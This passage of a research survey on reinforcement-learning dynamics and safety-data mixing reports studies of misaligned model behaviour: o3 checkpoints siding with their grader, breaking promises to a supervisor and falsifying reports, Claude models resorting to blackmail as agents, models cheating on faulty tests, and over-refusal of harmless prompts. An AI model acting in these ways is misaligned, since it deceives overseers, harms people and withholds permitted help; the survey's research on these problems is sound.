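The Price equation measures how much selection changed a trait but doesn't explain why high-reward answers had more of it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which van der Weij and colleagues wrote with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a framework for finding the reason. The framework, trait selection decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It is meant to identify which pressure is responsible for a harmful trait, so that developers can address the cause. The researchers checked the framework against measurements from several reinforcement-learning pipelines and models.

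One of its predictions is that more varied training, with the same total computation, favours strategies that work across environments. A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose a model makes 100,000 attempts, split evenly between environments. With 10 environments, it has 10,000 attempts to learn the tricks of each one, but with 1,000 environments it has only 100. A strategy that works everywhere can improve through all 100,000 attempts in both cases.

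Reward-seeking is the general strategy that worries safety researchers most. A reward-seeking model works out what its grader, the process that scores its answers, will reward, and acts on that. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, treats the emergence of reward-seeking as a race. In each environment, the expected reward is

R = p·a + (1 − p)·b,

where p is the probability that the model reasons about reward, a is its average reward when it does, and b is its average reward when it relies on skills specific to that environment. The pressure toward reward-seeking is proportional to p(1 − p)(a − b). If p starts at 0.001, this is tiny. Meanwhile b rises as the model learns, and if it catches up with a first, reward-seeking has no advantage left.

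Training on more environments can change which behaviour wins. If learning to reason about reward in one environment makes the model do so in others, the small pressures from each environment add up, which doesn't happen for skills that don't transfer. In the simulations, reward-seeking needed more environments to win when its starting probability was lower. *Physics of RL* describes this boundary as nearly a straight line on a log-log plot.

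This result assumes that reward-seeking initially earns more reward than other skills and transfers at least as well. The model also sorts every attempt into two types and assumes that the effects of different environments add together. One reader objected that arithmetic also transfers well and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Varied training could equally favour careful reasoning or honesty, if they raised the reward in most environments.

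### Reward-seeking in o3 and Olmo 3

Reward-seeking is difficult to measure in a real model because, when the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that pursues the grader's approval behaves exactly like one that does what the developers want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what the model had learned about its grader.

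They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards a certain style of code and users prefer the opposite style. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. The measure is the difference between the copies:

gap = rate of the style when the grader prefers it − rate when users prefer it.

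A positive gap means the model sides with its grader. Documents about only the grader wouldn't show this, because a helpful model might reasonably infer that users want the same thing. The researchers repeated the test with OpenAI's leadership and with a fictional European law in place of users.

They applied the method to four checkpoints (saved versions) from one reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew from the early to the late checkpoints. Gaps between the other parties changed much less, so the later models hadn't just become more responsive to the documents in general. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and uncertain on the other two.

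The most important result for safety comes from a task in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then needed that tool to finish. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished.

| Checkpoint | Broke its promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewards honesty |
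|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint could look either more honest or much less honest than the early one, depending on what it had learned about its grader. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed the same pattern.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose preferences they already knew. They trained three copies of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, but on three of four sets of tasks its results showed the copy trained to please users siding slightly with the grader. They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests. Its average gap on one coding style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. In a similar version of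 another model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points.

These measurements on language models show that sensitivity to the grader increased during the o3 run, but not which kind of selection caused the increase. Reward-seeking may have started out more common than the alternatives, received more reward when the grader made mistakes, or benefited from the variety of tasks. Distinguishing these explanations would require several runs that differ in only one of these respects. The results also don't show whether earlier training on good motives would have lasted, since this run had no safety training.

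*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and found no comparable increase in reward-seeking. This is evidence that RLVR doesn't always make a model more reward-seeking. It doesn't contradict the o3 result, because the two models were trained differently, and the toy models predict that the outcome depends on the starting point and the variety of tasks.

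## What happens when a small share of safety data is mixed into a large run

The o3 run in which reward-seeking grew contained no safety training, so it can't show whether a small amount would have helped. In an experiment OpenAI published in June 2026, Jagadeesh and colleagues replaced 5% of an ordinary reinforcement-learning mixture with conversations that reward traits such as honesty. They compared the resulting model with one trained on the ordinary mixture alone.

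### Replacing 5% of a reinforcement-learning mixture

A language model wrote the conversations from descriptions of 15 traits and 12 domains, including medicine, law and engineering. In one, a user asks whether a medical trial the model cited earlier really exists. Every conversation has its own rubric, a list of things a good answer should do and mistakes it should avoid. In the medical trial example, the model earns reward for plainly withdrawing the claim and for not inventing another citation.

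Both models started from the same weights and used the same amount of computation. On new conversations that tested seven of the traits, the baseline scored 0.406 and the model trained with the 5% scored 0.607, improving on every trait. The researchers also ran 53 tests that were developed independently of their dataset and covered deception, cheating on programming tasks, health advice and other behaviour. The model trained with the 5% did better on 44 of them, and the average gain was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

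Removing 5% of the ordinary data didn't make the model less capable. Its score rose from 71.5% to 76.2% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 23.4% to 30.5% on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering.

In three further runs, the researchers changed the contents of the 5% or the reward for it:

| Conversations in the 5% | Reward | Result compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
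| All 12 domains | Beneficial traits | Better on 44 of 53 independent tests |
| Health only | Beneficial traits | Better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health |
| All except health and science | Beneficial traits | Better on health and mental-health tests |
| All 12 domains | General helpfulness | No significant improvement on any of 10 tests |

The health-only run is the best evidence that the model learned something general. Its score for not cheating on programming tasks that it can't complete honestly rose from 0.136 to 0.400, even though the added conversations were all about health. The run with the helpfulness reward used the same conversations as the main experiment, so the reward must have made the difference. The ordinary mixture probably rewards helpfulness already, so another 5% would be redundant.

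Some of the improvement came from refusing more often. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of the prompts in the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the baseline, and 2.7% of everyday requests, compared with 1.5%. On prompts that neither model refused, it still did better on 19 of 20 tests, by 0.110 on average. But seven of the 20 tests measure the trained traits directly. The average gain was 0.199 on those seven and only 0.061 on the other 13, and the gain vanished on a test of scheming and on one of deception in the model's reasoning. On 16 tests built from real user traffic, the average gain was 3.6 points. The transfer to other behaviour looks real, but it is probably smaller than 9.1 points.

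### How far the result counts against crowding out

If the other 95% of the mixture had completely crowded out the trait rewards, the two models would have scored about the same, so the experiment rules out complete crowding out at this share. It doesn't rule out partial crowding out, because the researchers didn't train a model on the trait conversations alone. If such a model had scored 0.75, that would suggest the ordinary data kept the mixed model from learning a good part of what it could have, but the published comparison would be the same.

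Five percent is also a large share by the standards of earlier training stages. It is about 250 times the share that OpenAI's documents about AI behaviour would make up in a large midtraining stage. Jagadeesh and colleagues tested only a 5% share, so we can't tell from their results how small the share could get before the effect faded.

The rubrics also made the signal easier to learn from, because they rarely give every answer in a GRPO group the same score. Suppose a rubric has four criteria and each answer has an independent 40% chance of meeting each one. At least two answers would get different scores in more than 99.9% of groups of eight, so nearly every prompt would contribute to training. A 5% share of rubric-graded conversations could therefore provide far more useful training than a 5% share of prompts that test for rare violations.

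### A few hundred refusals among 20,000 instructions

Supervised fine-tuning avoids the problem of tied rewards because every example has a target answer. In an early experiment, very little safety data was enough. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added between 100 and 2,000 harmful instructions, most paired with a refusal, to 20,000 general ones. They fine-tuned two LLaMA models and one Falcon model, with 7 or 13 billion parameters.

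Without the safety examples, the smaller LLaMA model gave unsafe answers to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Its answers became less harmful with 100 safety examples, or 0.5% of the data, and much less harmful with 500 to 1,000. Its scores on general tests barely changed. These models had only been pretrained, so they were learning to refuse rather than retaining refusals from earlier safety training.

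With 2,000 safety examples, the model also refused or objected to more than half of the harmless test questions that sounded dangerous, such as how to kill weeds. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training data had too few harmless examples of this kind. Gradient starvation would produce the same result if the model had learned to refuse based on alarming words alone.

*Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) reports a similar problem in a small model for Brazilian Portuguese. Its developers added many more refusal examples while keeping the amount of general data fixed, which cut the general share from about 49% to 10.6%. Unnecessary refusals nearly doubled. The safety data may have crowded out helpfulness, though the developers changed the number of refusal examples and the general share together, and they tested only a few dozen prompts.

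Nobody trained a model on the safety examples alone in either experiment. The LLaMA results show that a few percent of safety data can be enough to teach a simple behaviour in a small fine-tuning run. Bianchi and colleagues say they don't know whether larger models need the same number of examples.

### When more safety data makes a model less safe

Several 2026 experiments mixed safety data into fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as mathematics. Before fine-tuning, the models already refused some or most harmful requests, and training on the task alone made them comply more often. The safety data therefore had to preserve those refusals as well as teach any new behavior.

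In *GR-SAP*, Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026) kept the total number of examples fixed and raised the safety share from zero to 30%. To make the safety data, they had each model write harmful requests and answer them, then replaced its unsafe answers with refusals. Across five tasks, a 10% share lowered Llama 3's average rate of harmful answers from 6.3% to 0.6%, with little effect on accuracy.

A larger share of safety data often gave worse results. For Llama 3 trained on word problems, the rate of harmful answers to a set of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) was about 23% without safety data, 0.9% with a 10% share, and 8.1% with a 30% share. Crowding out can't explain the increase from 0.9% to 8.1%, because a larger share should be crowded out less. Fang and colleagues suggest that too much added data makes the model worse at distinguishing what to refuse, but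 they didn't test this.

Another possible cause, based on their data, is that the researchers ran out of the most useful safety examples at a 30% share. These were requests that the model had originally answered unsafely. The average rate of harmful answers was 5.0% without them and 0.6% when they were included with corrected answers. They made up less than 10% of the generated data, and the researchers aimed for them to be half of the safety examples, but only while the supply lasted. After that, the researchers may have filled the rest with requests that the model already refused.

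Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataRx*, studied which examples to choose. They added one safety example for every 100 task examples and measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. The safety examples came from two public datasets, Aegis and BeaverTails. These are the averages over seven tasks:

| Safety data added | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
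|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
| BeaverTails, selected | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |
| Aegis, random | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| Aegis, selected | 4.3% | 4.6% | 30.0% |

Safety data that made up only 1% of the examples had a large effect, which was good or bad depending on the data's quality. The set of word problems had 7,168 examples, so the safety data consisted of about 72. When Llama 3 trained on the word problems alone, its attack success rate was 31%. Adding 72 random examples from Aegis lowered this to 5%, while adding 72 from BeaverTails raised it to 68%. Zhang and colleagues blame noise in BeaverTails. Among the examples that their method ranked lowest is a supposedly safe answer that starts to help a user slip an insect into someone's food.

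Their selection method looks for behaviour that the model lacks. It compares the model's internal activations on an answer with the average activations for 100 refusals and for 100 harmful answers:

s = cos(h, refusals) − cos(h, harmful answers),

where h is the activation on the answer being scored and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The method averages s over all layers. It does this once for the answer in the dataset and once for the model's own answer to the same request, and ranks the example by the difference. For a question about defacing Mount Rushmore, the dataset's refusal scored 0.14 and Llama 3's own answer −0.10, so the difference was 0.24. If the model already refuses, the difference is close to zero and the example ranks low.

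A simpler test supports the idea. The researchers split harmful requests into those the model already refused and those it answered, then paired every request with the same one-sentence refusal. In all three models, training on the answered requests led to lower attack success rates than training on the refused ones. This is expected, since the refused requests were largely redundant as training examples.

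Zhang and colleagues also varied the share of safety data added to the word problems. Adding more randomly chosen data from BeaverTails made the models less safe. A little data from Aegis helped a lot, but adding more sometimes raised the attack success rate again, perhaps because the selected examples covered too few kinds of harm and the models overfitted to them. Settings that made a model safer usually also made it refuse more harmless requests.

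### A possible case of crowding out

The averages in *DataRx* hide a difference between tasks that looks more like crowding out. Mistral trained on between 69 and 102 random Aegis examples in each of these mixtures:

| Task | Attack success rate without safety data | With 1% from Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing what a pronoun refers to | 77.1% | 15.7% |
| Choosing the end of a sentence | 75.6% | 16.4% |
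| Word problems | 90.3% | 27.9% |
| Translation | 67.5% | 66.7% |
| Programming | 81.9% | 80.7% |

About 100 safety examples made Mistral much safer when the rest of the data was multiple-choice questions, but had almost no effect when the rest was programming. One explanation is the length of the answers. Suppose a refusal has 30 tokens and there is one refusal per 100 task examples. If each task answer has 3 tokens, the refusal supplies 9% of the tokens that the model learns to produce. If each task answer is a 300-token program, the refusal supplies 0.1%. When the loss is averaged over tokens, long task answers dominate the gradient, so the safety examples' share of the training signal is much smaller than their share of the dataset.

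This remains a guess, because Zhang and colleagues didn't compare the tasks in this way or train Mistral on the Aegis examples alone. Qwen2.5 doesn't fit the pattern, since the same share of random Aegis data lowered its attack success rate from 20.7% to 3.2% when it trained on programming. Training on code or translation might also change how a model responds to harmful requests for reasons unrelated to length. One could test the guess by repeating the programming run with the safety examples weighted to supply the same share of the loss as they do when mixed with multiple-choice questions.

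### Safe in conversation, unsafe with tools

Safety training can also fail because the data left something out, which is probably why Claude 4 models resorted to blackmail. Claude Opus 4's safety training consisted mostly of conversations. When it was tested as an agent, acting through tools such as email, it resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs.

Kutasov and colleagues ran a test that helps separate this from crowding out. They trained a smaller Claude model with a reduced version of the same post-training that focused on the safety data. The model's rate of harmful behaviour as an agent fell only slightly and levelled off early in training. If other data had been crowding out the safety data, removing much of it should have helped far more. The test is limited because it used a smaller model and the researchers don't describe a matching run with the full mixture.

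Safety data that resembled the tests didn't always help much either. The researchers fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 30 million tokens in which an AI agent resists a temptation much like those in the tests. This lowered the rate of harmful behaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the answers also explained the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%. The 3 million tokens of ethical advice to users worked equally well, although they contained no tool use. In one step of making that dataset, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written description of the values it wants Claude to have. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

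Conversations that teach a model why some actions are wrong can also teach it to behave well as an agent. Even examples of agents behaving well can fail if they don't teach those reasons, so a gap in coverage isn't necessarily caused by a missing format.

The format of the safety data still has some effect. Kutasov and colleagues took reinforcement-learning environments with harmful requests and added descriptions of tools the model never needed and more varied background instructions. The requests stayed the same, but behaviour in the agent tests improved faster. Gradient starvation is one possible explanation. If every safety example is a plain conversation, the absence of tools always accompanies careful behaviour, and a model could come to depend on that cue. When some of the examples include tools, the cue no longer reliably predicts when to be careful.

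The same gap appears in other models. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested five models on 2,304 prompts and found that they often refused a request in conversation but carried it out when they had a tool. In the worst case, a model carried out 66% of the requests it had refused in conversation. In four of the models, the internal signal behind refusals was weaker when the model was choosing an action. Restoring the signal prevented only a minority of the unsafe actions in four of the five, so the weaker signal can't fully explain the gap.

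But training on text alone sometimes carries over to tool use. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), fine-tuning on written refusals without any tool calls lowered harmful tool use by 19.6 percentage points in Llama 3.1, 54.8 in Hermes 3 and 61.5 in Mistral Nemo. Each result comes from a single run, and other runs were inconclusive. The trait conversations at OpenAI also had some effect on tool use, which they weren't designed to train. In one test, the model still used tools deceptively in 67.8% of cases, down from 91.3%.

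### An experiment to tell crowding out from missing coverage

A model that is safe in conversation and unsafe with tools might have learned a general lesson from its safety data if other training hadn't interfered. Or the data might never have taught that lesson. Three training runs with the same number of safety examples could distinguish these explanations:

| Training data | Behaviour with tools if other data crowds out safety | Behaviour with tools if coverage is missing |
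|---|---|---|
| Safety conversations alone | Safe | Unsafe |
| Safety conversations and task data | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Half safety conversations, half safety examples with tools, and task data | Unsafe | Safe |

Raising the share of safety conversations would be a reasonable response to crowding out, but it would do little about missing coverage. A model can have both problems at once, so in practice the results would probably fall somewhere between the two cases.

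The task data might also teach unsafe behaviour, for instance by rewarding an agent for finishing a job by any means. In the first two runs, that would look like crowding out. A fourth run could replace the agent tasks with the same amount of mathematics. If the model then behaved safely with tools, the content of the agent tasks would have caused the unsafe behaviour, rather than the amount of other data. Kutasov and colleagues think that neither their ordinary tasks nor their rewards caused the blackmail, partly because safety kept improving during later reinforcement learning. But those runs used only environments meant to teach harmlessness, so they are weak evidence about the effect of training on ordinary tasks.

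One experiment comes close to isolating the effect of coverage. Bianchi and colleagues trained models on safety data with harmful requests phrased either as questions, such as "How do I break into a house?", or as instructions, such as to write a guide to doing it. The models trained on questions complied with harmful instructions more often than those trained on instructions. Both groups had the same general data and the same amount of safety data, so stronger competition from other data is unlikely to explain the difference.

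*Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) finds a similar gap between training tasks and new ones. Its models learned to imitate either a teacher that completed tasks safely or one that ignored safety. Both teachers were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but the safe one was much harder to imitate on new tasks. The paper argues that what counts as safe depends on the task in complicated ways, so more training on the same tasks may not be enough. Crowding out doesn't explain this result well, because the models had learned the safe behaviour on the training tasks.

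## Whether earlier safety training survives later training on other things

Training on safety data in a separate stage avoids crowding out, but later stages often contain little or no safety data and can overwrite what the model learned.

### Why a separate stage leaves safety exposed

Safety data in a training mixture limits the damage that other data can do. If the other data moves the weights in a direction that raises the loss on the safety examples, the gradient from those examples grows and pulls the weights back. If safety training was a separate stage that has already ended, later training has no safety examples to provide this correction.

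Whether earlier safety training survives depends on how strongly the later data pulls against it, and for how long. Suppose safety training leaves one shared weight θ at 0, where the safety loss ½θ² is lowest. The later task has the loss ½ · 0.01(θ − 1)², which pulls the weight toward 1 a hundred times more weakly than the safety loss pulls it toward 0. If safety data made up 5% of the later mixture, the weight would settle at about 0.16, where the two pulls balance. Without safety data, it eventually reaches 1. At a learning rate of 0.1, it covers about 10% of the distance in 100 steps and about 63% in 1,000.

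Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) gave an early demonstration that later training can weaken safety training, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which already had safety training, and tested them on 330 harmful instructions. Ordinary instruction datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly made both models less safe. Harmful examples did much more damage. Fine-tuning on ten of them cost less than $0.20 and made GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with nearly any harmful instruction. Ten examples that contained nothing harmful but taught the model to put obedience first had a similar effect.

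Qi and colleagues suggest that the damage from ordinary data may occur because the model forgets its safety training or because helpfulness is in tension with harmlessness. If the second explanation is right, such data isn't neutral, because a dataset in which the assistant always does what the user asks is also evidence against refusing.

### Gains that lasted through ordinary training

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether what a model learns in pretraining survives post-training. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. For one model, they added 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI system faces a high-stakes choice and acts well. They gave the models questions with one aligned and one misaligned option. Before post-training, the model with the added documents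 chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 45% for the model without them.

Both models then went through the same post-training, which included about 4 billion tokens of supervised fine-tuning. With a system prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, their misalignment rates afterwards were 9% and 34%. When the researchers put 500 million tokens of the documents into a short stage at the end of pretraining, instead of spreading them over the whole run, misalignment after post-training was only two percentage points higher.

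This post-training was a fairly easy test of whether the earlier training survives. About 7% of the fine-tuning conversations were safety examples, mostly about toxic content and dangerous requests, and they probably didn't conflict with the earlier documents. The post-training included no reinforcement learning, and the models were too small to test realistically as agents. After post-training, a model that had trained on documents about misbehaving AI systems was also less misaligned than the model with no added documents, so some of the benefit may come from familiarity with the subject rather than from examples of good behavior.

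Zhao and colleagues tested whether safety training survives a later stage that contains no safety data. Their method, safety mid-training, uses harmful and ordinary prompts in the same format. For each prompt, the base model writes a document describing the goal, the relevant knowledge and the possible consequences, then reasons to an answer. A second model filters the results. Training on about 200 million tokens of this material lowered the average attack success rate from 34.1% to 6.6% for Qwen3-4B and from 25.4% to 4.9% for Qwen3-8B.

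They then fine-tuned each model on about 10,000 examples, either half safety and half general or general only. For comparison, they did the same with models trained on 1.3 billion tokens of data from Tice and colleagues. These are the attack success rates after fine-tuning:

| Training before fine-tuning | 4B, half safety | 4B, general only | 8B, half safety | 8B, general only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
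| None | 10.8% | 13.6% | 12.6% | 11.6% |
| Data from Tice and colleagues | 7.3% | 14.5% | 4.6% | 18.0% |
| Safety mid-training | 5.5% | 7.6% | 3.4% | 5.1% |

Most of the gain from safety mid-training survived. The benefit of the other documents disappeared when the fine-tuning data contained no safety examples.

However, fine-tuning on the general data alone also lowered the 4B base model's attack success rate, from 34.1% to 13.6%, perhaps because the data's worked reasoning followed the same format as safety mid-training. The comparison was also uneven because the mid-trained models learned from reasoning they had written themselves, while the models in the middle row learned from another model's. When the fine-tuning examples came from Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead, the mid-trained 4B model's average attack success rate over three mixtures rose from 5.9% to 9.4%. That is still far below the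 26.2% for a model without mid-training, so the uneven comparison explains only part of the advantage.

The gain also survived a short run of reinforcement learning, in which Zhao and colleagues trained 4B models with GRPO on 5,000 prompts. Removing the safety prompts and rewards from that run lowered the final safety score by 13.2 points for the ordinary base model but only 1.4 points for the mid-trained one.

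### Gains that faded under harmless data

A similar gain mostly disappeared in *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026). Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained Llama 3.1 8B on roughly 2,500 documents that linked AI assistants with compassion for animals. The model scored 76.8% on a test of moral reasoning about animals, compared with 40.4% for a model trained on questions and answers with a similar message. After both models trained on 2,500 unrelated instruction examples, they scored 47.9% and 41.7%. After 5,000 examples, they scored 52.2% and 51.7%, and the difference was no longer significant.

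The drop from 76.8% to 47.9% is better evidence of overwriting than the equal scores are. The comparison model had also learned about compassion for animals, and its score rose during the unrelated training, so the equal scores don't prove that the documents had no lasting effect.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that their results differ from those of Tice and colleagues because they added documents to a model that had already learned to follow instructions. But instruction tuning also greatly reduced compassion scores in another of their experiments that started from a base model. The amount of data may matter more, since Brazilek and Tidmarsh used about 5 million tokens, roughly a thousandth as many as Tice and colleagues. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which another model scores the answers, did not reduce compassion scores.

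De la Fuente and Conmy (2026) test overwriting more cleanly in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*. They used model-spec midtraining, an Anthropic method that trains a model on documents about its intended values before fine-tuning it on examples of those values. They measured how often Qwen3-32B misbehaved as an agent in scenarios that tempt it to put its own interests first. Later fine-tuning on harmless data removed 88% of the improvement when the model had trained only on the examples, and 39% when it had trained on the documents first. General ability stayed intact, so an ordinary capability test would not have revealed the loss.

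They also trained the model on ordinary instructions with answers written by the original Qwen3-32B. Mixing these with the alignment examples preserved the good behaviour, but adding them afterwards eroded it. This points to overwriting rather than crowding out, because the harm depended on when the model saw the ordinary data. The source of the answers may matter too, since training on the original model's answers could pull the weights back toward their earlier values. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the later examples came from the model that had already been through safety mid-training.

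OpenAI midtrained a model about the size of o4-mini on the documents from Tice and colleagues, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to reason about mathematics and code, with no safety training. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, it still did better than a model that had not been trained on them, though by less than in the original study. On tests of agents, its average score was not significantly different from that of a model trained on documents about misbehaving AI. Scores on the multiple-choice questions stayed level or fell only slightly during reinforcement learning, so later training overwriting the earlier training may not be the main reason for the result on agents. The documents may simply have had little effect on behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

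### Overriding 190 million tokens with 164 examples

*Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) examined what happens when a few later examples oppose the earlier training. The study used an invented world in which AI clerks assign ships' crews to trading runs. A clerk can follow a charter and pick a crew by its qualifications and whose turn it is, or maximise profit by picking the cheapest crew.

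They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with 110 billion parameters, on documents about clerks who follow the charter. The 190 million tokens consisted of about 47.5 million tokens seen four times. After general instruction tuning, the model learned the task from 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit pointed to the same crew. In another version, 164 of the examples, or 2%, had the model choose the cheapest crew when the charter required a different one. The table gives the share of new cases in which models followed the charter when the two rules disagreed:

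| Model and midtraining | Ambiguous examples only | 2% favour profit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, general text | 22% | 8% |
| Gemma 3 12B, 50 million tokens on the charter | 65% | 9% |
| Gemma 3 27B, general text | 43% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 27B, 190 million tokens on the charter | 75% | 5% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, general text | 37% | 5% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, 190 million tokens on the charter | 90% | 13% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, 1 billion tokens on the charter | 89% | 17% |

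The effect was weaker in the opposite direction. After midtraining on documents about profit, GLM-4.5-Air chose the cheapest crew in 92% of cases. Adding 2% of examples that favoured the charter lowered this to 46%, but the model still chose the cheapest crew more often than it followed the charter (38%).

The change was hard to detect by talking to the model. The two versions of GLM-4.5-Air midtrained on the charter were about equal in how well they knew its clauses, how often they recited them and how likely they were to say that rules should come before profit. They differed when they had to assign crews. The version trained with the conflicting examples also began to follow the charter less often as the cost of doing so rose.

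The researchers caution that they ran most conditions only once, used few model families and relied mainly on one simple fictional setting. They built their method from public descriptions and expect that leading developers have better methods.

### Why the other 98% did not protect the charter

A share of 2% would normally be a weak signal. Here it had little competition, because the other 98% of the examples gave no information about which rule to follow. Let p be the probability that the model follows the charter when the rules disagree. An ambiguous example has the same correct answer under both rules, so it gives no gradient on p. If a share c of the examples favours the charter and a share d favours profit, and the model can't tell in advance which kind it is facing, training settles where c(1 − p) = dp, or

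p = c / (c + d).

The formula doesn't include the share of ambiguous examples, so with c = 0 and d = 0.02, p gradually falls toward zero however large that share is. GLM-4.5-Air had reached 13% when training stopped. If the other 98% of examples had favoured the charter, the model would have settled at 98%. With 10% of examples on each side and 80% ambiguous, the formula gives 50% whatever the model learned in midtraining. Baines and colleagues tried that mixture and found that it removed most of the effect of midtraining.

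The 164 conflicting examples gave the model only about 1,000 to 4,000 tokens to learn from, because training computed the loss only on the answers, which made up about 2% of each example. Once the model had learned the task, the ambiguous examples probably produced little error, and the conflicting ones accounted for much of the remaining error. This may also help explain why a 5% share was enough for Jagadeesh and colleagues, if the rest of their mixture had little to do with honesty.

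Later training on the conflicting examples weakened the effect of midtraining itself, rather than moving every model by the same amount. With ambiguous examples only, the odds that GLM-4.5-Air would choose the charter's crew over the cheapest were about 19 times as high with midtraining as without it. With the conflicting examples, they were only about 3 times as high. The learning rate may have contributed, since it was ten times higher in the final stage, but that stage trained only a small set of added weights, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

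### Rules the later training never used

Developers hope midtraining will cover situations they can't demonstrate in later training. To test this, Baines and colleagues fine-tuned models entirely on examples that favoured the charter, but in which only five of its seven clauses decided the answer. Models learned those five almost perfectly with or without midtraining. On the other two, midtraining raised GLM-4.5-Air's rate of following the charter from 19% to 53%, and Gemma 3 27B's from 26% to 37%. The gains were smaller when the midtraining documents described these two clauses without a worked example.

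In a second setting, the models learned eight rules of an invented programming language called Python 4 from documents, and were then fine-tuned on solutions that used only four of them. Afterward, they used the other four less often than before. Nothing in the fine-tuning data indicated that those rules were wrong, so this is another case in which training on part of what the models had learned weakened the rest.

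Reinforcement learning also reduced the charter's influence, even though no training examples conflicted with it. The researchers used GRPO on ambiguous cases to train a version of Gemma 4 26B that answered without reasoning first. After GRPO, the increase in charter-following from midtraining was only 8 points, much smaller than after supervised fine-tuning on the same kind of cases. Before GRPO, the midtrained model chose the cheapest crew in 32% of cases and the charter's crew in 26%, so part of the reduction may have come from GRPO amplifying the more common behaviour. When the model reasoned first, it sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

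### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the later data relates to the earlier data. Gains usually lasted when the later data supported the earlier lesson. Kutasov and colleagues found that documents about Claude's constitution, combined with stories about well-behaved AI systems, lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment, the benefit of constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning in environments that rewarded harmlessness. Anthropic also found that model-spec midtraining helped with every amount of later alignment data tested, from 1,250 to 80,000 examples, but these examples taught the same values as the documents.

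Baines and colleagues repeated the model-spec experiment with some of the later examples reversed. With midtraining, Qwen2.5-32B's rate of harmful behaviour as an agent rose from 6% with no reversed examples to 31% with 2% reversed and 67% with 20% reversed, which was as high as before any alignment training. Without midtraining, reversing 2% raised the rate from 44% to 65%. Midtraining therefore protected the model, perhaps because the other 98% of the examples supported it. The increase to 31% is still far larger than the formula for p suggests, but the formula describes cases like those in training, and here the training examples were answers to questions while the tests involved agents. Qwen3-32B was more resistant and returned to its original rate only when 80% of the examples were reversed.

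Neutral data is harder to define than conflicting data. Training on general instructions can reward constant compliance, but it can also reinforce careful reasoning, as it seems to have done for Zhao and colleagues. Their later training stage was short, and a much longer one might have eroded more of the earlier safety training.

Another difference is that some studies measured habits and others measured motives. Refusing a harmful request is a habit that shows in the answer, and general training data rarely includes a request that would test it. Following the charter and seeking profit are motives that can produce identical answers, so a model can switch from one to the other without making mistakes on ambiguous examples. But conflicting data can remove habits too. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on a dataset of just ten harmful examples removed most of its refusals. Zhao and colleagues did not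 test whether refusals learned in mid-training would survive if 2% of the later examples complied with harmful requests.

Model size explains less about whether safety training survives. The larger models learned a lot from the charter documents and Gemma 3 4B learned nothing measurable, but the larger models were hardly better at resisting the conflicting examples. Safety mid-training lasted about equally well in Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. OpenAI used a larger model than Tice and colleagues did and saw weaker effects, but its post-training also differed, so size may not be the reason.

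Conflicting data can come from a faulty test in a reinforcement-learning environment, as well as from an attacker or a labelling mistake. A faulty test can reward cheating even if the developers wanted honest work. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would reduce the risk of a model learning to cheat in environments with faulty tests. None of these experiments measured how many faulty environments a large run could contain before a midtrained model began to cheat.

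## Which remedies work for safety objectives

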